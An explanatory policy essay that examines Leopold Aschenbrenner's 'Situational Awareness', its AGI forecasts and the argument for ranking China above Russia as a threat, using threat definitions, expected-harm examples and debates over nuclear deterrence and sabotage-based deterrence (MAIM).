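# China first or Russia first: "Situational Awareness" and the ranking of state threats in AI policy

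## The essay "Situational Awareness" and its case for a race with China

Since 2024, people working on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States have disagreed about which hostile states deserve attention first. Some see AI as above all a contest with China, which the United States must win because the winner will dominate everyone else. Some critics reply that China is not running that race. Others say that Russia and Iran are already doing harm, and that governments should deal with them before preparing for a Chinese system that does not yet exist.

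The best-known statement of the China-first view is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Silicon Valley had talked for years about a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy paper on how the government might run and protect one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later formally recommended such a project.

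*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, explained that the title phrase, in military and business use, means understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan and make decisions. A pilot with situational awareness perceives what is happening around the aircraft, understands what it means and predicts what will come next. AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as whether people are testing it. Aschenbrenner used it to claim that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, could see the future of AI. He thought they deserved to be believed because they had "trusted the trendlines" when others laughed, though he allowed that they might turn out to be "an odd footnote in history". Their inside knowledge was about AI, however, while much of his argument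 is about what the Chinese government will do.

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping humans in control of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak, and had sent the board a memo about security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his record, adds that he turned down a departure agreement with a non-disparagement clause, giving up shares he valued at close to a million dollars. He launched an AI-focused investment firm at the same time as the essay.

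### The forecast underneath the argument

The case for a race depends on a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive. Aschenbrenner builds it in *From GPT-4 to AGI* by counting "OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. He counts them for compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and for algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as one OOM. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's training compute grew roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and better algorithms added one or two. In his comparison, the total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

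He then projects the same trends through 2027 and expects 3 to 6 further OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, or a 100,000-fold increase. He also expects "unhobbling" gains from changes such as letting a model use tools or reason at length before it answers. He concludes that another jump of that size makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". AGI usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but Aschenbrenner's test is a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He admits that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training data.

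He singles out AI research because automating it would speed up everything else. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he assumes that a leading lab in 2027 will have tens of millions of AI chips, and he estimates from prices at the time of writing that they could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments would leave about 100 million automated researchers. He expects them to compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one or less, even with limited compute for experiments. He thinks this "intelligence explosion" would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, by about the end of the decade. If he is right about the speed, a country a few months behind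 would face a rival with much more capable systems.

### The premises and the conclusion

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the argument of *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, has four.

1. Superintelligence gives whoever leads in it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by outbuilding the United States and by stealing its algorithms or its models.
3. A Chinese victory could make dictatorship permanent.
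4. Only a healthy lead leaves time to make superintelligence safe, because a treaty would break down.

Therefore, he concludes, the United States must win.

Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, well dug in, against an American-led coalition that was no larger but was twenty to thirty years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 soldiers killed and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 killed and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that after a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough. He argues that such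 a lead could even overcome nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Gulf War does not support this last claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

"Situational Awareness" describes China as behind in 2024 and not yet trying very hard. It says the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders did not yet take AGI seriously. The introduction announces that the AGI race has begun, but this chapter describes a race expected to start once China's leaders take AGI seriously. The essay argues that China could catch up through its industrial capacity. Chinese firms could already make chips of the same generation as the ones OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Huawei's version gave two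 to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, but the essay argues that China could bear this handicap because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. It expects the largest clusters to run short of electricity first, and in the previous decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner thought China would close the rest of the gap by stealing American AI research. He expected American algorithms, if kept secret, to be as useful as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but in *Lock Down the Labs* he described thousands of employees with access to them, almost no background checks and researchers gossiping at parties. Some people object that stolen methods are useless without the tacit skill of running large training jobs. He answered that Chinese labs have that skill, and that an insider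 could explain the methods in a one-hour call. He worried most about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because even if China had fallen far behind, it could copy an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robot forces would obey a single leader, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent, which would remove the usual ways such regimes end. He writes that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", so he reasons from its record: the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and Xi Jinping's indefinite rule. Anyone who controlled the technology could use it in the same way, and in *The Project* he worries that the head of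 an American AI company could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government. He argues that the United States differs because its courts, laws and elections have restrained the people who command its weapons.

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner calls the control of much smarter AI an "unsolved technical problem" and believes that researchers can solve it if they have time. They might need, say, six months' delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up a two-month lead but not a two-year one. A treaty between the United States and China to go slowly could also buy time, but he rejects it because of "breakout", in which one party secretly abandons the agreement and sprints. American and Soviet arms cuts in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built more would have gained little. When arsenals are close to zero, or technology is moving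 fast, a small secret programme can upset the balance. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, every signatory has a motive to cheat and a reason to fear that the others will. He would therefore negotiate after the United States has clearly won the race. It would promise China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the benefits, and they would accept limits on what they build.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. The essay treats military dominance and permanent dictatorship as the stakes, and the race as urgent because China can compete. It also claims that a treaty would not hold, and a reader who rejects only that claim can still favour negotiation. The argument also rests on an assumption not numbered above, that superintelligence is coming soon. If it is decades away, most of the urgency disappears. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares his reasoning to a series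 circuit, in which one failed component breaks the whole.

Aschenbrenner thinks winning the race will take more than faster research. He considers protecting the labs from spies the most pressing task, and he doubts that private companies can do it alone. He expects the U.S. government to be running AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure facility. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join as partners.

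### What the essay says about Russia, Iran and North Korea

Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" more than two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia has almost no part in his argument. Across the introduction and the chapters on forecasts, industry, security, China and the government project, he names the country twice, both times in a list. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that "Russia, Iran, North Korea, and so on" are capable hackers who will also get superintelligence if security stays poor. In *The Project*, he says the United States must stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using their own superintelligence to hold the world hostage.

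Two further passages mention Russia only in passing. One lists existing dangers that Aschenbrenner says the AGI race will make worse, beginning with "Putin is on the march in Eastern Europe" and continuing with war in the Middle East and China's designs on Taiwan. In the other, he argues that companies cannot keep states out, citing Russian hackers who stole the emails of Microsoft executives and government emails that Microsoft hosted. In the next sentence he returns to China, with an expert's estimate that it could probably steal AGI weights even from a lab that had made an all-out private effort to protect them.

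Iran has a similar place. He treats it as a possible thief of model weights. He also uses its attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted 99 per cent by the figure he quotes, as another example of superior technology winning. North Korea gets more attention. He uses "North Korea-proof" for a standard of security that labs have yet to reach. On the scale he takes from Google DeepMind, level 3 would hold off a state like North Korea, and level 4 would give some chance against a top-priority effort by the strongest states. DeepMind put itself at level 0. He also cites the US government's assessment that North Korea has a national bioweapons programme with "limited ability" to engineer organisms genetically, and asks what would happen if stolen superintelligence removed that limit.

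"Situational Awareness" ranks states by their chance of reaching superintelligence, so the harm that Russia or Iran does with its current weapons has very little effect on the ranking.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner dated many of his claims, so readers can check them, and the technical ones have held up well. He expected models to improve sharply once they could spend longer thinking about a problem, and OpenAI released o1, a model built to do that, within months. He also expected AI to master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within one or two more generations of models. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60 per cent, and specialists with doctorates scored about 80 per cent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that a Google model had reached 94.3 per cent by May 2026. He was also right that electricity would constrain the American build-out and that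 natural gas would fill much of the gap. The same review cautions that anyone who followed industry analysts closely could have made most of these predictions.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for AI investment was too low, while his forecasts for company value and AI revenue were too high. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* put worldwide AI investment at about $500 billion in 2026. Metatrends' *Investing in the Singularity*, an investor's newsletter, gives a projection of $750 billion for the largest cloud companies alone. Aschenbrenner also expected a $10 trillion company by about 2026 and, by the middle of that year, a big technology firm with AI revenue of $100 billion a year. In May 2026 Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion, and Google had not reached $100 billion a year in AI revenue.

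The deadline for Aschenbrenner's central forecast, AGI by 2027, is still a year away. An early reply in Lawfare called the forecast too bullish because it relied on several unproven assumptions about deep learning that would take new tools and more time to realize. Progress since then has been closer to Aschenbrenner's trendlines than to what the reply predicted.

Aschenbrenner's political predictions have fared worse. By May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but it set national laboratories to work on AI for science and left the companies independent. Aschenbrenner had praised the limits on chip exports and wanted the government to get more serious. Instead, the government scrapped a broad export rule in May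 2025 and announced that December that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent levy. It also approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to firms in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though he had warned against building AI data centres in Gulf autocracies. Some of his political deadlines run to 2028, so these predictions could still come true.

The forecasts about China are the hardest to score. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. That window has closed, but a successful theft would leave little public trace. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", while *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concludes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, which tighter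 security at American labs would not have prevented. Aschenbrenner also expected a national mobilisation by Beijing. *How did Leopold do*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges Chinese companies much more competitive than in 2024 but finds "little or no evidence" of a Chinese push to scale up towards AGI. He set no date for the mobilisation, so it may yet come, though his predictions about government decisions are the ones he has most often got wrong.

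## What it means for one threat to be nearer than another

Aschenbrenner and the critics who would put Russia first both use the word "threat", and part of their disagreement is about what it means.

### Threats, rivals and risks

Security analysts usually break a deliberate threat into capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is the means to do harm, such as missiles or skilled hackers. Intent is the wish to use those means against a particular target. Opportunity is a way to reach the target at a moment when an attack could work. A government that has tanks and wants to conquer an island still needs ships to get them there. The *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010), a glossary from the US Department of Homeland Security, names only capability and intent as the usual elements for estimating the likelihood of a terrorist attack. A textbook chapter on *Threat Analysis* adds opportunity.

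DHS distinguishes a threat from a hazard, such as a badly maintained storage tank, which can hurt people without anyone intending it. A competitor wants something that others also want and may pursue it without harming anybody, as when France and the United States compete to sell fighter jets. A rival is a competitor whose gains a government counts as its own losses, usually over many years. A rival becomes a threat when it also intends harm and has some way of causing it. The race framing, which treats AI policy as above all a contest between the United States and China, can blur these distinctions. A race to build a powerful AI system first is a competition, and the winner is a threat only if it would use the system against others.

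Risk is a broader idea than threat. FEMA, the US disaster agency, uses the DHS definition, in which risk depends on both the likelihood of a bad event and its consequences. The DHS lexicon illustrates likelihood with an imaginary site that has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, a 10 per cent chance that the guards fail to stop the attack, and a 30 per cent chance that the security equipment then fails too. The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 per cent. Only the 5 per cent describes the threat, and the other two numbers describe the defences. The same hackers therefore pose a larger risk to an AI lab with poor security than to one with good security.

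### Walt's theory of why states fear each other

In his influential *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, argued that states form alliances in response to threats, whereas balance-of-power theory holds that they join together against whichever state is strongest. Siding with the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies.

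In his account the level of threat has four components:

- aggregate power, meaning a state's total economic and military strength;
- geographic proximity;
- offensive capability, meaning forces suited to attacking others and not only to defending territory;
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe the state to be.

A weak state with hostile aims can therefore alarm its neighbours more than a powerful one that is content with the status quo. Walt (2021), in *Will Europe Ever Really Confront China?*, applied the theory to China and found that Asian governments had reason to worry on all four counts. Europeans also viewed China unfavourably, including 71 per cent of Germans, but it was too far away to invade Europe, blockade it or send millions of refugees to its borders. Walt expected European governments to support Washington on issues such as human rights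 and sensitive technology, but to do little to help it balance China militarily.

These judgements can age quickly. In the same October 2021 column, Walt called the return of a Russia able to dominate Europe "exceedingly remote". Four months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Walt was right that Russia could not dominate the continent, and it has not come close since. European governments began to rearm anyway, because a state can endanger its neighbours without being able to rule them all.

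Walt's theory describes how governments behave, and governments can misjudge each other's intentions. Its four components also include no rule for weighing a future weapon against a present one, which matters for AI because Aschenbrenner's case against China concerns an offensive capability that nobody has built yet.

### Four senses of "nearer"

People who call Russia a nearer threat than China could mean that Russia will do harm sooner, that it is closer on the map, that it is more likely to do harm in a given period, or that the harm it might do depends less on technology that does not yet exist.

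Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, so it comes first in time. It also comes first in probability, because some harm from Russia next year is close to certain. But any estimate needs a named harm and a period, because the chance that Russia bombs Ukraine next month is very different from the chance that it attacks a member of NATO. Russia already has missiles, drones and nuclear warheads, whereas the superintelligence that China might use to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could defeat or disarm every rival, has not been built.

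Distance depends on where the observer is. Russia shares a border with Finland, Poland and the Baltic states. It is also closer than China to the United States, with less than 60 miles of water between Alaska and the Russian mainland, but this matters little because both countries have missiles and hackers that can reach any American city. China is much closer to Taiwan than Russia is. Russia is therefore the nearer threat in all four senses for a European government and for Washington, but not for Taipei.

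Russia is a nearer threat than China because it is at war and China is not, but the gap is much narrower when Russia's current army is compared with what China can do now instead of with a hypothetical Chinese superintelligence. China would not need superintelligence to attack Taiwan. In its 2022 strategy, the Department of Defense accused both countries of already using non-military means against the American defence industry.

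A threat can also be near in time but improbable. North Korea already has nuclear weapons and could launch them tomorrow, yet an attack in any one year is unlikely. Officials often use the word "imminent" to cover both time and probability, and in 2026 people in Washington argued over whose job it is to decide when a threat is imminent.

China can be the greater threat even though Russia is nearer. The greater threat here is the state that could do more harm over the long run if it chose to. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* describes China as the second most powerful country in the world, more powerful relative to the United States than any state since the 19th century, and able to afford still more military spending. Russia's economy was worth about $2 trillion in 2024, against $26 trillion for the NATO members other than the United States. Nuclear weapons are the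 main exception to Russia's relative weakness, since it has the world's largest arsenal.

### "Pacing challenge" and "acute threat"

The US Department of Defense had already named this difference in its *2022 National Defense Strategy*, which called China the "pacing challenge" and Russia an "acute threat". The department sent Congress a classified version in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and published an unclassified one in October.

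A pacing threat is the one that planners must measure their decisions against (Garamone, 2022, *New Strategy Seeks to Reinvigorate Deterrence in a Changing World*). The Department of Defense chose China because it was putting pressure on Taiwan and other neighbours and modernising nearly every part of its armed forces. The department called Russia an "acute" threat, a word that referred to time. Mark Cancian, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said in Breaking Defense's *The upcoming defense strategy dubs Russia an 'acute threat'* (2022) that it described something "happening today" and not a long-term challenge. Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, said in the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III Holds a Press Conference* that officials had chosen the word carefully. In his view Russia, unlike China, could not challenge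 the whole American position over the long term, but its aggression was an "immediate and sharp threat".

The Department of Defense's *NDS Fact Sheet* ranked China, the greater threat, ahead of Russia, the nearer one. It prioritised China in the Indo-Pacific and "then the Russia challenge in Europe".

The 2026 strategy, which the renamed Department of War published in January, keeps China ahead of Russia but puts defence of the American homeland above both. The department calls Russia a "persistent but manageable threat to NATO's eastern members". In 2022 the Pentagon had used "persistent" for a lower tier of dangers that included North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups. Russia was still at war in Ukraine, so a change in its behaviour does not explain the milder label. The department argued that European members of NATO are much richer than Russia and can take the lead in their own defence,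 and that threats in Europe are "less severe for us but more so for them". According to the German Marshall Fund's *The US National Defense Strategy*, the strategy's treatment of every adversary depends above all on that adversary's ability to threaten the homeland.

The 2026 strategy is also softer about China. The department wrote that it did not want to dominate or humiliate the country, and a "decent peace" was possible on terms Beijing could accept. It still plans a strong defence along the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) likewise found a changed tone and a continued emphasis on deterrence.

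Neither strategy mentions AI in its main passage on China. Two administrations with very different foreign policies put China above Russia because of its economy, its armed forces and its conduct in Asia, so someone who rejects Aschenbrenner's forecast can still put China first.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government faces two hostile states. State A is at war and sabotages other countries' infrastructure. It has a 50 per cent chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. State B is at peace but may one day have a weapon that could do $1 trillion of damage. The chance that it uses this weapon is 0.5 per cent within two years and 10 per cent within fifteen. These numbers are invented.

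Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

| | Over 2 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 × 0.5 × $10 billion = **$10 billion** | 15 × 0.5 × $10 billion = **$75 billion** |
| State B | 0.005 × $1,000 billion = **$5 billion** | 0.10 × $1,000 billion = **$100 billion** |

State A is the larger threat over two years, and State B is the larger threat over fifteen. Two officials could agree on every number in the example and still rank the states differently if one is planning for the next budget and the other for the next generation of weapons.

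The right time horizon depends on the decision. An official deciding whether to subsidise a chip factory needs a fifteen-year estimate, which is of little use in deciding where to send air-defence missiles this winter.

The 15-year ranking is fragile because State B ranks above State A only if the chance of its attack is above 7.5 per cent, since 7.5 per cent of $1 trillion is State A's $75 billion. The DHS lexicon calls this break-even analysis. Analysts work out how probable an attack would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, then ask whether the real probability is higher. The method helps here because analysts can count State A's past attacks, but State B has never used its weapon, so the probability that it will is a matter of judgement.

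Beliefs about how soon AI will arrive can also settle the ranking. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's forecast might put State B's two-year chance at 2 per cent, which gives an expected harm of $20 billion and ranks State B first on both horizons. People who disagree about whether China or Russia is the greater threat may therefore disagree because they expect superintelligence at different times.

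A well-known weakness of expected harm is that an advocate can put almost any threat first by making the imagined loss large enough, because there is no agreed dollar value for something like a permanent dictatorship. If State B's weapon could do $10 trillion of damage, its expected harm over two years would be $50 billion at the same 0.5 per cent probability, five times State A's. Defenders of the method answer that some losses really are that large, and that governments should give extra weight to losses from which nobody could recover. That is a good reason to take State B seriously, but the probability remains just as uncertain. If the true two-year chance were 0.05 per cent, State B's expected harm would be $5 billion and State A would rank first again.

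### Where the next dollar should go

A government's spending should depend on how much harm each extra dollar prevents, which a ranking of the two states does not show.

Suppose the government has $1 billion to spend and cares about the next fifteen years, over which State B is the larger threat. Spending the money on countering State B cuts the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 9.8 per cent and prevents $2 billion of expected harm. Spending it on countering State A cuts the yearly chance of sabotage from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, which prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, or $15 billion over the period. The money should therefore go to countering State A. These figures are invented too, and different ones could reverse the answer. If State B could build its weapon only by stealing research, and $1 billion of better security cut the chance of an attack to 7 per cent, spending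 the money on that security would prevent $30 billion of expected harm and would be the better choice.

The answer can also change as spending rises, because governments tend to buy the most effective measures first. A second billion against State A might lower the yearly chance only from 40 to 37 per cent, for a benefit of $4.5 billion. Attackers also respond to a defence by changing the time, target or method of attack, which DHS calls "threat shifting". If State A moved half of the sabotage that the first billion would have stopped to undefended sites, the benefit would fall from $15 billion to $7.5 billion, which is still more than the $2 billion from spending on State B.

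A person can believe that China is the greatest long-term threat and still want the next dollar to go to Ukraine's air defences. Protecting AI labs from Chinese spies may prevent enough harm for its cost that even someone who thinks Russia is more dangerous today could support it. Some measures, such as securing model weights, protect against thieves from several countries.

### Two test cases

A state that is weak in AI but has invaded a neighbour has shown that it can do harm and that it intends to harm that neighbour. The invasion does not show intent towards other countries, so a distant government still has to ask whether it is a target and whether the state could reach it. Weakness in AI does not reduce the damage the state can do with its existing weapons. It may not keep the state from using AI either, because running a leading model is much easier than building one. Anyone can download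 an open-weight model, and a capable spy service might steal a better one. Such a state is a near threat to its neighbours, and how great a threat it remains over fifteen years depends on how much the war drains it.

A state that is strong in AI but at peace is harder to classify. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and has nuclear weapons, but American planners do not treat it as a threat because they see no hostile intent. Some planners prefer to ignore intent, since a government can change its mind much faster than its opponents can build defences. Walt similarly says that states hedge because the future is uncertain. That uncertainty justifies some precautions against any powerful state, but not ranking that state first. A government that judged by capability alone would have to prepare for war with its own allies.

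The case against China therefore needs evidence about its intent as well as its chips and models, and Aschenbrenner's evidence of intent is mostly the Chinese Communist Party's record at home. The American defence strategies of 2022 and 2026 both describe China as powerful and growing stronger, but they differ on its aims. In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that China intended to reshape the international order, and in 2026 it wrote that China could accept a balance of power in Asia on terms favourable to Americans.

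## Would the first state with superintelligence dominate the rest?

Aschenbrenner puts China first because he expects superintelligence to give the first state that has it a decisive advantage. If he is wrong, China is still a powerful rival, but a government could weigh Chinese AI against Russian missiles as it would any other two threats.

### From automated research to military power

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares weapons research by superintelligent systems to going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that. Robots would then take over factory work. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year, which would let the leading country build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

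He also describes a quicker route for a country whose lead is only a few months. Before that country had rebuilt its own army, its first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking them, or threaten every opposing leader with drones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that "many frictions" could slow everything down. But he argues that the leading country would not need miracles, because a lead of twenty or thirty years in ordinary engineering was enough in the Gulf War of 1991.

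### What else explains the Gulf War

The American-led coalition won very easily, but some of the essay's figures need qualification. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead, and estimates have ranged from a few thousand to about 100,000. The essay's estimate is 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition's dead include soldiers who died in accidents. The 100 hours cover only the ground attack, which followed more than five weeks of bombing.

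Better equipment explains much of the result of the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition tank crews could see and hit Iraqi tanks at night and through dust before being seen themselves. The coalition also had months to move forces to Saudi Arabia almost undisturbed and fought in open desert, and no major power came to Iraq's aid. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the new technology worked so well because coalition troops were also far more skilled. Iraqi units made mistakes, such as digging poor positions, that the coalition could exploit with its new weapons. If Biddle is right, the same technological lead would have achieved less against a better army.

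A large lead in technology has not always brought victory. The United States had far more advanced technology than the Taliban and still lost after twenty years. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the United States failed at governing Afghanistan, which is harder than destroying an army. But his premise that the first state with superintelligence would dominate also has to hold against nuclear-armed states.

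### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed reply in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that superintelligence would not change this unless the state that had it could destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

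A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. If the enemy had 500 warheads and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be less than 1 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 500, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per warhead.

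This arithmetic assumes that the attacker destroys the weapons one by one. Aschenbrenner also imagines disabling them all remotely, and a single successful attack would make the arithmetic irrelevant. Fearon answers that nuclear states already keep much of their command systems off outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. The effects of an attack on communications would also wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

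Missile defence has similar problems. The defender has to cope with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and an enemy can avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A frightened state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon's examples are plausible, but several would make the world more dangerous, and he accepts that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence would carry risks too.

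His argument is weakest on timing, because countermeasures help only if the threatened state has time to build them. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired. Shipyards cannot respond that fast. But the attacker would still have to build its sensors and spread them across the oceans, and decoys are much quicker to make than submarines.

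Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can settle the question by listing countermeasures. They suggest that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks that people who allow AI any imaginable power can no longer discuss policy sensibly, and that some limits are firm. For example, no AI could predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it doesn't support the more specific claim that a lead of a few months would be enough to overcome it.

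Superintelligence could still matter a great deal in a conventional war. Fearon expects that the first country to use advanced AI in battle would have a chance of seizing territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that opens with AI-aided strikes on American forces in the western Pacific. He thinks the United States could protect its forces by hiding and moving them, and that better targeting would help defenders more than attackers in most wars. But someone who cares mainly about Taiwan could accept Fearon's whole argument about nuclear deterrence and still rank China as the top threat.

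### How long a lead would last

To turn a better drone design into a weapon, a country has to build a factory, train crews and work out how to use the drones. Fearon thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country makes its defence industry far more efficient, which is partly a political problem. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve unevenly, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would remove the bottleneck in production, which they might, but the leading country would first have to build them.

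Some decisions may stay slow however good AI becomes. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that AI can help armies observe and shoot, but people still have to judge what a war is for and what it is worth. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, or even by 2041, at about zero, which looks much less reasonable after the progress of 2026. The argument about judgement does not depend on that forecast, though it applies less to a war that ends within hours.

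The comparison with the atomic bomb may also mislead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Such a technology has no equivalent of the first bomb test, after which everyone knows who has the weapon. Domination is still possible. In the nineteenth century, industrial countries conquered much of Africa and Asia, but they did not gain the same power over European neighbours that were also industrialising. This suggests that a leader in AI might overpower countries that lack the technology but not one that is close behind.

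Espionage could keep rival states close behind the leader. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, argues that the leading companies cannot yet stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. He expects other states to remain "not far behind" by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to run what they steal. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and expects ideas about AI to leak in the same way. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Until then, the American monopoly did not keep Soviet forces out of Eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of Berlin, although the United States had few bombs and chose not to use them.

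Aschenbrenner says that China could steal almost everything from American labs, and also that a short lead could be decisive. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if the labs become secure in time, which is why he wants to lock them down, or if the theft comes too late to matter. A thief would also need chips. A country that steals an automated researcher but has a tenth of the computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies, so theft would shorten a lead without necessarily ending it.

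### Sabotage before anyone wins

An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives. If deterrence does not survive, the article sees a grave danger to international security whoever wins, partly because a nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still can.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they agree with Aschenbrenner that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect other powers to notice it and try to stop it. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance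 should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

The sabotage could range from covert interference in the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these buildings are too large, and give off too much heat, to hide easily underground. Governments would warn each other about what would provoke an attack, and would escalate in steps. The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on a threat to act first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. If MAIM worked, superintelligence might not make any state dominant, even if it were as powerful as Aschenbrenner thinks.

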